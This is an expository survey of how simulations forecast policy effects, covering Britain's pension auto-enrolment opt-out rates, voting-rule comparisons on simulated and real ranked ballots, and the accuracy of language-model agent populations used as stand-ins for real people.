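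### Automatic enrolment in Britain

In October 2012 Britain began requiring employers to put most of their workers into a workplace pension, starting with the largest firms. Workers can opt out, so the reform's effect depends on how many do.

The Department for Work and Pensions explained its forecast in an impact assessment of January 2010. The department started from surveys of employers and earnings, projected them to 2012, estimated which schemes employers would choose, and subtracted the people who would opt out. About 16 million private-sector employees would meet the age and earnings conditions. Roughly 34 percent of them would already have a good enough pension, which leaves about 10.6 million. If a quarter of those opted out, about 8 million would be saving more than before. The published range was 5 to 9 million.

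This is simpler than a full microsimulation, but it has the same limitation, since it doesn't model people's decisions. The modeller sets the share who leave. The Pensions Policy Institute's *How will automatic enrolment affect pension saving* (2014) also treats this share as an input, and works through several opt-out rates without calling any of them likely.

The department took its figure from a 2007 survey of workers' attitudes. It adjusted the answers for age, made assumptions about those who were unsure, and arrived at about 25 percent, with a range of 20 to 45. In *Individuals’ attitudes and likely reactions to the workplace pension reforms 2009*, Bourne, Shaw and Butt report a second survey, based on face-to-face interviews with 1,027 eligible workers. Two-thirds had never heard of the reform. Asked what they would do if their employer enrolled them "tomorrow", 65 percent expected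 to stay, 20 percent said they would definitely or probably leave, and 15 percent said it depended.

The National Audit Office's *Automatic enrolment to workplace pensions* (2015) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions originally assumed 28 percent of workers would opt out. Splitting the workers who were undecided in 2009 evenly between staying in and opting out gives 27.5 percent, though the department may have reached its figure another way. Its last forecast before the launch, in *Workplace Pension Reform* (2012), was that 8 million of the 11 million eligible people would save more, which implies about the same rate.

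| Figure | Share opting out |
|---|---|
| Assumption in the 2010 impact assessment | About 25% (range 20–45%) |
| Original assumption, according to the auditors | 28% |
| Observed at the 50 biggest employers, 2013 | 9% |
| Observed by August 2015, various estimates | 8–14% |
| Assumption after the 2014 revision | 15% |
| Observed in 2018/19, within a month of enrolment | 9% |

The actual opt-out rates were all below the 2010 range. The forecast of how many people would save more proved more accurate. The Department for Work and Pensions raised its central figure from 7 million to 9 million, the top of its earlier range. It told Parliament that cutting the assumed opt-out rate from 28 to 15 percent added about a million savers. Most of the other million probably came from new data showing that about a million fewer workers already had a good enough pension.

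### Why so few people left

If the department had counted only the 20 percent who said they would leave, its forecast would still have been about twice the real rate, so the undecided workers were not the main source of the error.

Automatic enrolment rests on evidence that people put off decisions about saving. After the reform, workers who did nothing got a workplace pension, which many of them would previously have lacked. The surveys, however, asked people to decide on the spot, and saying "I would leave" takes less effort than sending in a notice within a month. If 28 percent want to leave and one in three gets round to it, about 9 percent leave. The forecast left out the inertia that the policy relied on. The department's 2010 assessment cites American research on what people actually do when they are automatically enrolled in company pensions, but it based its opt-out rate on stated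 intentions.

A second possible reason is that contributions started low, but this explains little, at least for people's first month. The 2009 survey asked about paying 4 percent of one's wages, and 54 percent of those who expected to leave gave cost as the reason. The minimum for workers was only about 1 percent in 2012 and rose to 3 percent in April 2018. Yet the opt-out rate was the same in 2018/19 as in 2016/17, according to figures from the Department for Work and Pensions. These figures do not count people who stop paying in later.

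Workers may also have copied one another, as in Axtell and Epstein's model. By May 2015, 63 percent of working adults agreed that saving in a workplace pension was the normal thing to do. But according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Workers say we’re in to workplace pensions* (2013), 9 percent of workers at the first big employers opted out, when they had few others to copy, and the rate was the same five years later. Strong copying would probably have changed the rate over time, though the mix of employers changed too. Inertia alone is enough to explain the result.

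The surveys were better at predicting who would opt out. Workers under 30 were more likely to say they would stay, and more of them did. An early evaluation by the Department for Work and Pensions found higher opt-out among people aged 50 and over, and cost was the main reason people gave for opting out, as the survey had suggested. Opt-out was nearly double the average at employers that already enrolled new staff by contract, presumably because many of the workers left to enrol had already turned down a pension.

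Ireland's new scheme offers a second comparison of intentions with behaviour. It began in January 2026, and workers could first leave in July and August. In a survey described in Irish Tech News' *Strong Early Commitment to Ireland’s Auto-Enrolment Scheme*, fewer than a fifth of enrolled workers planned to leave or were unsure. According to a September report in The Irish Times (2026), just over 29,000 of 800,000 left, or 3.6 percent. As in Britain, fewer workers left than had said they might. But the two countries' rates are not directly comparable, because Irish workers must stay in for six months before they can leave, and by then they are used to the smaller pay packet.

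### Agent-based pension studies since 2020

Simulated workers would have given a better forecast only if the modeller had built in the inertia. Agents that acted on the 2009 answers would have left in the same excessive numbers, and copying would not have corrected the error.

Recent studies have mostly used reinforcement learning to work out how people should save or when they should retire. *Deep reinforced learning enables solving rich discrete-choice life cycle models* (2020) simulates people who make their own choices under Finnish social security rather than copying others. It solves the model with both reinforcement learning and a conventional method, and the results nearly agree. After a rise in the retirement age, both methods predict longer careers, and the average person's lifetime well-being is 11.769 on the model's scale by one method and 11.773 by the other. This comparison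 tests the learning method, but not whether the model matches how people in Finland behave.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Investment and Saving Strategy Selection* (2022) is closer to Axtell and Epstein, because information from an agent's peers affects how much it saves and how it invests. Its aggregate results agree with earlier research, but the model is simple, with two kinds of investment, and does not forecast the effects of a particular reform.

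*EconGym* (2025), a set of simulated economies for testing AI systems, has a pension task in which 1,000 simulated people imitate the choices American households reported in a 2022 survey. It tests five retirement ages from 60 to 70 and several kinds of pension authority. An authority trained by reinforcement learning kept the pension fund going for 165 years, nearly 100 years longer than one based on real data with a retirement age of 67. Nobody can check a forecast that long. The simulated households also learned from people who had never lived under a standard retirement age of 70, so their reaction to one is a guess.

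None of these studies appears to compare a forecast with a reform's actual results. No agent-based pension study from 2020 to 2026 seems to do so either, although one may exist in the actuarial or demographic journals.

Britain's records on automatic enrolment would allow such a test. Employers joined the scheme in order of size, largest first, between October 2012 and February 2018, so a modeller could calibrate agents on the largest firms, forecast the opt-out rate at the smaller ones, and compare the forecast with the actual rate.

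## Voting rules on simulated and real ballots

Pension forecasts can take decades to check, but simulations of voting rules can be checked against ranked ballots from real elections. These ballots can be recounted under other rules to find who would have won if people had voted the same way. Researchers have done such checks for instant-runoff voting, which Maine, Alaska and a number of American cities have used. Simulations with invented voters suggested that it often fails to elect a candidate who would beat each rival one-on-one, but this happened in only two of 182 real American elections. Simulations based on surveys of real voters come much closer to that rate.

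### Voters and candidates as points

Most voting simulations use a spatial model, in which a person's opinions are a point on a line from left to right, or on a map with one axis for each issue. The simulation works as follows:

1. The program draws random positions for the voters, often about 1,000 of them, and for a few candidates.
2. Each voter ranks the candidates by distance, nearest first. A voter at 0.1 who faces candidates at −0.4, 0 and 0.5 ranks the centre first, the right second and the left third.
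3. The program applies each voting rule to the same rankings.
4. It repeats this thousands of times and counts how often each rule elects a good candidate.

These voters follow one fixed rule, unlike the voters simulated with language models in the next section. Some simulations give voters no positions and make every ranking equally likely, a model called a random society.

The main rules are:

- **Plurality:** each voter names one candidate, and the one with the most votes wins.
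- **Instant-runoff:** voters rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority of first choices, the count eliminates the candidate with the fewest and passes those ballots to their next choice, until someone has a majority.
- **Approval:** voters mark every candidate they find acceptable, and the one with the most marks wins.
- **Borda:** with three candidates, a first choice earns two points and a second choice one.
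- **Condorcet methods:** the winner is the candidate who would beat every rival one to one, called the Condorcet winner. These methods need a fallback, because majorities can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

A common score for a rule is how often it elects the Condorcet winner when there is one.

### A squeezed centre

Suppose 100 voters rank three candidates like this:

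| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | Left | Centre | Right |
| 12 | Centre | Left | Right |
| 15 | Centre | Right | Left |
| 36 | Right | Centre | Left |

Plurality elects Left with 37 of the 100 votes. Instant-runoff voting eliminates Centre, who has only 27 first choices, and Right then beats Left by 51 to 49. But Centre would beat Left by 63 to 37 and Right by 64 to 36 in head-to-head contests, so she is the Condorcet winner. Under approval voting, she gets 100 approvals and wins if everyone approves two candidates, but loses to Left if everyone approves only one.

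Instant-runoff has a second flaw, called a monotonicity failure. Suppose 11 of Left's voters rank Right first instead. Right then has 47 first choices, Centre 27 and Left 26. Left is eliminated, and Left's remaining voters prefer Centre, so Centre beats Right by 53 to 47. Right loses the election because he gained supporters. The same thing happens if 12 or 13 voters switch, but if 15 switch, he wins outright.

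### Merrill's simulations

*A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems* (Merrill, 1984) compared seven voting rules using spatial models and random societies. *Examples*, the demonstration page of an open-source election simulator, repeats the experiments. The table gives the share of Condorcet winners each rule elected in the repeat, for elections with two related issues. "Wide" means that candidates' opinions vary as much as voters', and "narrow" means half as much.

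| Rule | 3 candidates, wide | 3 candidates, narrow | 5 candidates, wide | 5 candidates, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 81% | 56% | 57% | 22% |
| Instant-runoff | 94% | 72% | 79% | 36% |
| Approval | 86% | 84% | 74% | 72% |
| Borda | 91% | 89% | 87% | 84% |

The five-candidate figures are within two points of Merrill's own, which he published in 1988 and which Accurate Democracy's *Compare One-Winner Voting Systems* reproduces.

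Instant-runoff does badly when candidates crowd near the middle, because the most central one has close rivals on several sides and so gets few first choices. *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (2025) reports the same effect on a single left–right line, where the central candidate often has the fewest first choices even when she is closest to the median voter. Approval and Borda do better because they also count support from voters whose first choice is someone else.

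The score depends heavily on the assumptions, which can also change the ranking of the rules. With five candidates, instant-runoff elects between 36 and 95 percent of Condorcet winners in the repeated experiments, depending on how widely the candidates vary, how many issues there are and whether voters' opinions on them are correlated. Borda beats instant-runoff in most of the spatial versions, but not in the one where instant-runoff scores 95 percent.

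### Voting strategically

Voters can sometimes get a better result by misstating their preferences. In the example, 11 of Left's voters could put Centre first under instant-runoff, which would eliminate Left and elect Centre instead of Right. Dishonest voting can also change the result under Condorcet methods. If Right's 36 voters rank Centre last, Left beats Centre by 73 to 27, Centre still beats Right, and Right still beats Left. There is then no Condorcet winner, and Right wins if the fallback is instant-runoff. Theorists proved in the 1970s that with three or more candidates, every rule except dictatorship gives someone a reason to vote dishonestly in some elections, so the practical question is how often this happens.

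Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, tested 54 rules. They counted an election as resistant to strategic voting if no group of voters who preferred another candidate to the winner could elect that candidate by changing their votes while everyone else voted honestly. Their largest source was a series of 610 German surveys in which people rated politicians. They treated every set of three politicians in each survey as a separate election, for a total of 126,637. They also used the ratings to measure how often each rule elected the candidate with the highest total rating.

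| Rule | Resistant elections | Elects the highest-rated candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 98% | 94% |
| Condorcet, with instant-runoff as fallback | 98% | 95% |
| Plurality | 77% | 90% |
| Approval | 72% | 95% |
| Borda | 62% | 95% |
| Adding up the voters' ratings | 18% | 100% |

Borda did well in Merrill's simulations, where everyone votes honestly, but Green-Armytage and colleagues found it among the easier rules to manipulate. Their results on strategic voting were very similar with American survey data, a spatial model with eight issues and one other mathematical model. The random society and the one-dimensional spatial model gave different results, but Green-Armytage and colleagues consider those two less like real elections. Because their measure counts opportunities for manipulation rather than attempts, and voters would need to know how others planned to vote and then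 act together, real manipulation should be rarer under every rule.

Instant-runoff failed to elect the Condorcet winner in at most 2 percent of the survey-based elections, compared with 6 to 28 percent of Merrill's three-candidate ones. The 2 percent limit follows from the 98 percent figure, because whenever instant-runoff elects someone else, the majority who prefer the Condorcet winner to that candidate can elect her by all ranking her first, so the election isn't resistant.

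Tideman and Plassmann (2014), in *Which voting rule is most likely to choose the “best” candidate?*, used a spatial model that can produce ballots with the same statistical structure as real ones. Among 14 rules, the Black rule, which elects the Condorcet winner or, if there is none, the Borda winner, generally performed best. Plurality was one of the three worst.

### When extra support hurts

Ornstein and Norman (2014), in *Frequency of monotonicity failure under Instant Runoff Voting*, estimated how often a winner could lose by gaining support. Their model has three candidates, two issues and 1,001 voters. They proved that a failure is possible exactly when two conditions hold. A majority must prefer the last-placed candidate to the winner, and the last-placed candidate's first choices, *c*, must satisfy

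$$c > \frac{V+2}{4},$$

where *V* is the number of voters. The winner must still be short of a majority after gaining votes, so the other two must have about half of the first choices between them. The runner-up must also drop below the last-placed candidate, who therefore needs more than a quarter. In the example, Centre's 27 first choices are just above the threshold of 25.5.

Ornstein and Norman ran 5,000 elections for each of four patterns of opinion and for campaigns of different lengths. Failures occurred in 0.7 to 51 percent of all elections and in at least 15 percent of the close ones, meaning those that met the condition on *c*.

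The Condorcet winner lost most often, around 50 percent of the time, when the electorate was split into two camps, one 1.5 times as large as the other. Two candidates in the larger camp took about 30 percent each, and the third candidate took the other 40 percent. The count eliminated one of the two similar candidates, who was the Condorcet winner about half the time, and the other usually won. Voters lose little from this because the winner has nearly the same opinions as the Condorcet winner.

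Other estimates vary just as widely. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023) cites theoretical figures from under 1 percent to 33 percent, the latter for extremely close elections.

Ornstein and Norman concluded that reformers should be wary of instant-runoff. In *Comments on Ornstein and Norman*, the political scientist Jack Nagel (2013) accepted their analysis but not that conclusion. He pointed out that every voting rule has some logical flaw, so a failure rate for one rule means little without the rates for its competitors. With three candidates, the ordinary two-round runoff fails in exactly the same cases as instant-runoff. He also expected close three-way races to be rarer in real elections than in the simulation, because elections tend to have two serious candidates.

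### Burlington and Alaska

Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, collected the ballots from 182 American instant-runoff elections in which no candidate had a majority of first choices. They used a program to search each election for flaws.

| Flaw | Elections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Condorcet winner loses | 2 | 1.1% |
| Removing a losing candidate changes the winner | 3 | 1.6% |
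| More support would make the winner lose | 3 | 1.6% |
| Less support would make a loser win | 2 | 1.1% |
| Some voters would gain by ranking fewer candidates or staying at home | 1 | 0.5% |
| Some voters would gain by putting a compromise candidate first | 7 | 3.8% |
| The winner ends without a majority of all ballots cast | 95 | 52% |

The search could have missed a few of the rarer flaws. But Graham-Squire and McCune estimate that at least 100 more elections had a first-round majority, which guarantees that the Condorcet winner wins. Including them would lower the first figure to 0.7 percent or less. *BallotRank* (2026) covers a larger set of 538 American elections, and it also discusses only two in which instant-runoff failed to elect the Condorcet winner.

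The first case was the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. First choices split 37 percent for the Republican, Kurt Wright, 34 percent for the Progressive, Bob Kiss, and 29 percent for the Democrat, Andy Montroll, almost the same as in the example. The count eliminated Montroll, and Kiss beat Wright by about 250 votes. On these ballots, Montroll would have won head to head against both Kiss, by 4,067 to 3,477, and Wright, by 4,597 to 3,668. If 750 of Wright's voters had put Kiss first, the count would have eliminated Wright, and Kiss would have lost to Montroll. Burlington later repealed the system.

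The second was Alaska's special election for the US House of Representatives in August 2022. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, had 75,799 first choices, and the Republicans Sarah Palin and Nick Begich had 58,974 and 53,810. Begich came last and was eliminated, and Peltola then beat Palin. But the ballots show that, one on one, Begich would have beaten Palin by about 101,000 to 64,000 and Peltola by about 88,000 to 79,000. If 5,400 people who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last had stayed at home, Begich would have won, and they would have got their second choice instead of their third.

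The same three candidates ran again that November, along with a fourth who got less than 2 percent. Few people seem to have voted strategically, and Palin again got about 5,000 more first choices than Begich. This time Peltola was the Condorcet winner and beat Palin by a wider margin. This one election suggests, but doesn't prove, that real voters seldom take opportunities to vote strategically, even after seeing exactly how the last count went.

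Other rules have flaws on real ballots too. Fox and Bruyns (2025) applied five versions of Borda to 421 American elections in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*. Under these versions, a candidate can't lose by gaining support, and a candidate with a majority of first choices rarely or never lost. But the versions more often gave voters a reason to shorten their ballots or put a compromise candidate first.

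### Why the simulated rates are higher

Random opinions are less orderly than real ones, so they produce more voting cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In Merrill's random society, about 24 percent of elections with five candidates have no Condorcet winner, meaning a candidate who beats every other one-on-one. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, looked for cycles in surveys covering 253 national elections in 59 countries. They found one cycle, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when they weighted the survey to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Most people seem to judge parties along one or a few shared lines of conflict, which makes cycles unlikely.

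Another reason is that few real races are close three-way contests. *Closeness Matters*, a simulation study of instant-runoff with three candidates, also concludes that monotonicity failures become very common in such races. Ornstein and Norman's lower limit of 15 percent applies only to close races, whereas the American rate of 1.6 percent, or three failures in 182 elections, covers every election without a first-round majority. If about 20 of those elections were that close, three failures would match the 15 percent limit. If many more were, the simulated rate was too high.

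Real ballots can also hide a failure, because many voters rank only one candidate. Suppose only 8 of Left's 37 voters in the example name a second choice. Centre then has 35 votes against Right's 36, although opinions haven't changed. Right is now the Condorcet winner on these ballots, so no failure is recorded. The example has unusually many short ballots, since 29 of Left's 37 voters name only one candidate, while typically about 35 percent of all voters do so in American three-candidate elections. But a centre candidate with a smaller lead would lose it with fewer missing rankings. The 1.1 percent rate on real ballots may therefore understate how often instant-runoff rejects the candidate most people would prefer.

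### Simulating short ballots

*Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) added short ballots to an earlier simulation by Atkinson, Foley and Ganz. They had placed voters on a left–right line according to their answers to a large American survey, picked four voters at random as the candidates, and repeated this 100,000 times for each state. In that simulation, Condorcet winners were usually much closer to the median voter than instant-runoff winners, and Atkinson, Foley and Ganz recommended Condorcet methods to reformers worried about polarisation.

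McCune and colleagues first rebuilt the model with a different survey question and got a similar result. In Alaska, for example, the average instant-runoff winner was 36 percent further from the median voter than the average Condorcet winner. They then changed how voters behave, in three ways:

- Voters leave out candidates who are too far from them. The team set the cut-off so that the share of one-name ballots matched real American elections.
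- Voters stay at home if no candidate is close to them.
- Voters misjudge each candidate's position by a random amount.

With all three changes, the gap between the two rules shrank by 35 percent in Alaska and by about 75 percent in Michigan. Short ballots had the largest effect and misjudged positions the smallest. The gap narrowed partly because Condorcet winners became less moderate, as voters on the wings stopped ranking the centre candidate. In some states, the winners' average distance from the median voter almost doubled.

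The result depends on who casts short ballots. When voters shortened their ballots at random, the gap narrowed much less in many states. McCune and colleagues know of no thorough study of why people rank only one candidate, and note that a voter who strongly dislikes one candidate might rank everyone else just to put that candidate last. They matched the number of short ballots to real data but assumed the reasons for them.

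McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, asked how often instant-runoff voting elects the weakest of three candidates, under four definitions of "weakest". In most of their models, this happened in no more than 5 percent of elections. In some strongly polarised electorates, however, the candidate with the greatest average distance from voters won more than 20 percent of the time. They also examined ballots from Australia, Scotland and the United States, where such results were rare.

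### Candidates who adapt to the rule

Ranked ballots record how people voted under one rule, among the candidates who chose to run. Under another rule, parties might choose different candidates or policies. *Electoral Systems Simulator* (2026), an open program that compares ten voting systems across eight kinds of electorate, lists this as one reason real elections are hard to compare. Most simulations avoid the problem by fixing the candidates' positions in advance.

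In Ornstein and Norman's model, candidates can change position. Each one checks a simulated poll and takes a small step if that would win it more first choices. The model draws on earlier work on party competition, including a model by the political scientist Michael Laver, which he later developed with Ernest Sergenti. Laver's parties follow simple rules of thumb. A "hunter", for example, keeps moving in the same direction as long as its support grows, and otherwise turns back and tries another.

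The candidates' movement affected the failure rate. When opinions followed a single bell curve, all three candidates drifted towards the middle, which made close three-way races more common. When the electorate had several camps, they kept moving and close races became rarer. The candidates used the polls only to seek first choices, which is the right goal under plurality but is incomplete under instant-runoff, where a candidate also needs to be the second choice of a rival's supporters.

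Merrill's spatial simulations suggested that under plurality, two-round runoffs and instant-runoff, candidates who want to win would not all move to the median. If so, his cases with closely grouped candidates, in which instant-runoff did worst, may be less typical of real elections than his cases with widely spread candidates.

Candidates can also respond by not running. Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, used simulations to estimate how often a losing candidate could change the result by entering or leaving a race, and found that plurality gives candidates the most reason to leave. Instant-runoff less often gives them a reason to leave, but it did in Alaska, where Begich would have won and kept the seat Republican if Palin had withdrawn before the August election. Neither Palin nor Begich withdrew before November, and by then it would probably not have helped,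 because the ballots show that Peltola would have beaten either one alone.

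## Populations made of language-model agents

The simulated voters described so far rank candidates by distance, following a rule written by a programmer. Since about 2023, researchers have also built populations whose members choose using a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text. These populations often come close to people's average answers on familiar survey questions, but they have been much worse at forecasting how far a new rule changes behaviour, which is usually what a designer needs to know. In one careful comparison with two field trials, models tuned to each trial did no better than a forecast that nothing would change.

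### How such a simulation works

Most of these simulations follow the same steps:

1. The modeller draws personas, which are short descriptions of artificial people, from census tables, surveys or interviews.
2. For each decision, the program writes a prompt that combines the persona, its current situation and the rule, and asks the model for a choice or a number.
3. The model keeps nothing from one prompt to the next, so the program stores what has happened to each agent and copies the relevant parts into later prompts.
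4. Ordinary code, called the environment, applies the rule. It collects the tax, updates bank balances and rejects choices the agent cannot afford.
5. The program adds up or averages the choices, sometimes with a correction learned from real data.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms*, simulate an app like TikTok. Each user has a short-term memory of recent videos, which slowly turns into lasting preferences, and old memories fade unless the user keeps returning to them. The platform's rules, such as how it recommends videos, are separate pieces of code, so the team can change one rule and keep everything else the same. Wei, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Eco3S*, make a similar comparison by saving a simulated economy and restarting it from that point under another policy.

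Modellers who use language-model agents don't have to write the agents' behaviour. In MATSim, modellers had to specify how much a traveller minds paying a dollar, and Axtell and Epstein had to set a threshold for copying friends. Language-model agents work without these numbers and can react to things the numbers don't capture, such as an exemption, a confusing form or a feeling that the rule is unfair. The drawback is that modellers can't look up the rule the agents follow, whereas they can trace a hand-written agent's odd behaviour to the line of code responsible.

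The quality of the personas matters too. Matching age and occupation to the census separately gives the right shares of each, but may produce people who hardly exist, such as 22-year-old surgeons. Basing personas on better data seems to help. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) used a survey of Dutch social-housing tenants to build personas that record how much hassle, uncertainty and personal gain each tenant expected from an energy renovation. Adding these to GPT-3.5 Turbo's prompts, with instructions to weigh such costs before answering, substantially reduced its errors.

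### A tax planner made of prompts

The AI Economist trained neural networks to set taxes and to respond to them. In *LLM Economist*, the planner and its 100 workers all run on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and they learn only from what the program writes into their prompts. Workers' skills follow the income distribution in American census data for 2023. One persona is a 32-year-old founder who feels that higher taxes punish success.

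At each step, a worker chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours a week. Once per tax year of 128 steps, the planner can move the rate in each of the seven American tax brackets by up to 20 percentage points. The revenue goes back to everyone in equal shares. The score adds up the workers' well-being, with more weight on low incomes. The planner's prompt lists the best tax schedule so far and includes instructions to try different rates and then settle on a good one. The planner reached 84.9 percent of the best score with both instructions, 77.9 percent without the instruction to explore, and 63.0 percent without the instruction to settle.

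The planner's final schedule scored 93 percent higher than the 2024 federal one. A plain search that started from the planner's schedule and tried small changes scored 114 percent higher than the federal one. In a simpler version with three brackets, the Saez formula also beat the planner.

The personas have less influence than one might expect. The program tells each worker whether its last change in hours paid off and which way to go next, so its choice of hours is closer to a mechanical search than to a founder's judgement. Personality matters mainly when the language model decides whether each worker is satisfied with the tax. A dissatisfied worker loses a lot of well-being, with the penalty set so that being one bracket out of line cuts well-being by half. Some of the 93 percent therefore probably comes from the planner removing dissatisfaction that the same model had generated. The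 study ranks tax schedules against one another, and none of its scores depends on how real taxpayers behave.

The workers can also elect the planner. In a version with three workers, two kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up about a quarter worse off.

### Ten personas and a pandemic

Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, compared their agents with records. They created ten personas to represent the United Arab Emirates during COVID-19, nine of them expatriates, and ran them on Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a cheap Google model. Each prompt gave the persona, the date and a 0-to-100 index of how strict the government's restrictions were. The model returned the probability that the person would go to work, go shopping, use public transport and so on.

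Google published how far visits to such places had moved from their normal level. To turn probabilities into those figures, the team fitted a straight line for each type of place:

$$\hat{y} = \alpha\,\bar{p} + \beta,$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the personas' average probability. If α is 80 and β is −70, for example, an average probability of 0.4 gives a forecast of 38 percent fewer visits than normal. The team fitted the lines on data up to March 2021 and tested them on dates from October 2021. It compared the results with gradient boosting, a standard statistical method that combines many small decision trees.

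| Type of place | Typical error, gradient boosting | Typical error, personas |
|---|---|---|
| Shops and recreation | 23.17 | 14.42 |
| Groceries and pharmacies | 28.31 | 45.67 |
| Parks | 28.05 | 18.91 |
| Public transport | 38.72 | 52.55 |
| Workplaces | 70.45 | 7.55 |
| Homes | 6.13 | 15.41 |
| Average | 32.47 | 25.75 |

The reported 20.7 percent improvement comes entirely from workplaces. Without workplaces, the average error is 24.9 for gradient boosting and 29.4 for the personas. Gradient boosting's error of 70 points on workplaces suggests that it had failed there, perhaps because work patterns had changed since 2020, so outperforming it there is not difficult. The test also covered only ten dates.

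Much of the accuracy comes from the straight lines. Without them, the average error was 78.32. With one persona instead of ten, the error was 32.15, about the same as gradient boosting.

### Twelve million households

*S²-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), whose replay of China's 2018 tax cut was discussed earlier, works on a far larger scale. The team, based mainly at the University of Hong Kong, built 500 million household personas from survey data, each with 36 fields such as income, debt and education. The largest simulation used 12 million of them.

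The agents run on YN-mini, a small model trained on 2.9 million examples from household surveys. It scores a list of options instead of writing text. It predicted 74.6 percent of unseen answers correctly, compared with 71.8 percent for always guessing the most common answer to each question. None of the 13 other models on the full test did better than that guess, although several were better than YN-mini at picking out the less common answers.

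In the main experiment, each household could put off a large purchase or borrow to pay for half or all of it, at 5 percent interest over two years. The program ran every household twice, with a purchase and credit limit of 20,000 yuan and then of 30,000. A separate ledger calculated a year of spending, cash and debt. The run took just under four hours on 14 graphics processors. The higher limit raised average spending by 2,887 yuan, year-end debt by 2,072 yuan and the share of households that defaulted by 1.7 percentage points. The experiment does not copy any real change in lending rules, so there are no recorded figures to compare with these results.

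The tax replay can be checked against recorded figures. The best model's average error in predicting a household's annual spending was 2 percent smaller than the error from assuming that each household would spend the same as before, but it underestimated average spending by a fifth. It also lowered spending by 904 yuan in response to a tax cut worth about 221 yuan per household over the simulated months, whereas a conventional model of a rational household raised spending by 250 yuan. The model that best predicted the level of spending therefore probably got the direction of the reform's effect wrong.

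### Testing a government announcement

GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, uses personas for a much less demanding task. Its *Before It Goes Public* (September 2026) describes Echo, a tool that shows a draft announcement to several personas and collects their reactions. The personas draw on transcripts of real focus groups, so an officer can trace a reaction back to something a Singaporean said.

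The team tried it on a sample Budget announcement of a $2 billion top-up to a scheme that helps employers pay for wage rises. The small-business owner persona complained about costs, regulation and staffing, and the "critical intellectual" persona asked what would change once the three years of funding ended. An officer can answer the owner's complaints with clearer wording, but the intellectual's question is about the policy itself.

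GovTech calls Echo's output "hypotheses, not conclusions", and wants it to sharpen focus groups rather than replace them. Echo makes no forecasts, so it has no hit rate. A fair test would be to run it before a focus group and count how many of the group's objections had already appeared in its output.

### Comparisons with real people

The best-known favourable result comes from agents based on two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 Americans. The agents predicted the interviewees' answers to a standard social survey 85 percent as accurately as the interviewees reproduced their own answers when asked again. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, cite this result but note that outsiders cannot get the data and that some survey questions may overlap with the interviews.

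In a harder test of their own, they gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions, ran 19 new studies on the same people, and compared 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answers and those of their "digital twin" averaged 0.20. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a prompt with only 14 demographic facts, 0.734 for a prompt with no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do better overall. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and income, which is a problem for anyone using them to design a benefit for the poor.

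*Eco3S* matches historical data more closely. Wei and colleagues simulated the decline of China's Grand Canal in the nineteenth century and found rebellion 125 percent more common in towns on the canal than elsewhere, compared with 117 percent in a published study of the historical records. The simulated figure is imprecise, though, because it compares rates of 0.54 and 0.24 that each varied by about 0.12 between runs. Rates of 0.42 and 0.37, which are within that spread, would give a gap of 14 percent.

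*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for policy. The researchers used models to predict whether each participant would get vaccinated in two field trials of ways to raise COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. They used GPT-4o as released, and trained four open models either on related experiments and surveys or on a pilot made up of a fifth of the trial's own participants. The table shows the forecast effects of two cash payments, in percentage points, on participants the models had not seen.

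| Forecast | Sweden, 200 kronor | Ghana, smaller payment |
|---|---|---|
| Real effect | +4.7 | +13.3 |
| GPT-4o as released | +4.2 | −5.5 |
| Open models trained on related studies | −5.0 to +45.1 | −13.0 to +13.5 |
| Open models trained on the pilot | +1.6 to +2.8 | +1.8 to +6.6 |
| The pilot's own estimate, no model | +2.6 | +22.4 |

After training on the pilot, the models predicted vaccination rates within sampling error of the real ones in most groups. But they had reproduced the pilot data, including its chance variation, without learning how the payments affected vaccination. Across all five Swedish treatments, their typical error was 2.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.3 for a forecast of no effect. Checking only whether the simulated population resembled the real one would not have revealed this problem.

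The real effects are uncertain, especially in Ghana, so the trials cannot rule out that a model learned something. The models were also far from the strongest available in late 2026. Size does seem to help in a related field, forecasting clinical trials. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) compared each model's skill with and without information about the treatment. A large model's skill score fell from 0.570 to 0.462 without it, while the smaller models lost hardly any skill. Even so, the large model kept about four-fifths of its skill without knowing the treatment. The same check would suit a policy simulation. If the forecast is nearly as good when the prompt leaves out the new rule, it mostly predicts what people would do without the rule.

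### Answers that are too alike

In 154 of the 164 outcomes that Peng and colleagues measured, the twins' answers varied less than people's. The twins were closer to a model with no persona than to the people they were meant to copy. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) also found less variation in simulated answers to a survey of trust in health care, which bunched around the middle of the scale. In the Hong Kong simulation, none of the 2.4 million households headed by someone aged 65 or over chose to make the purchase under either limit. Li and colleagues want to check this against real demand before anyone relies on the simulated differences between age groups.

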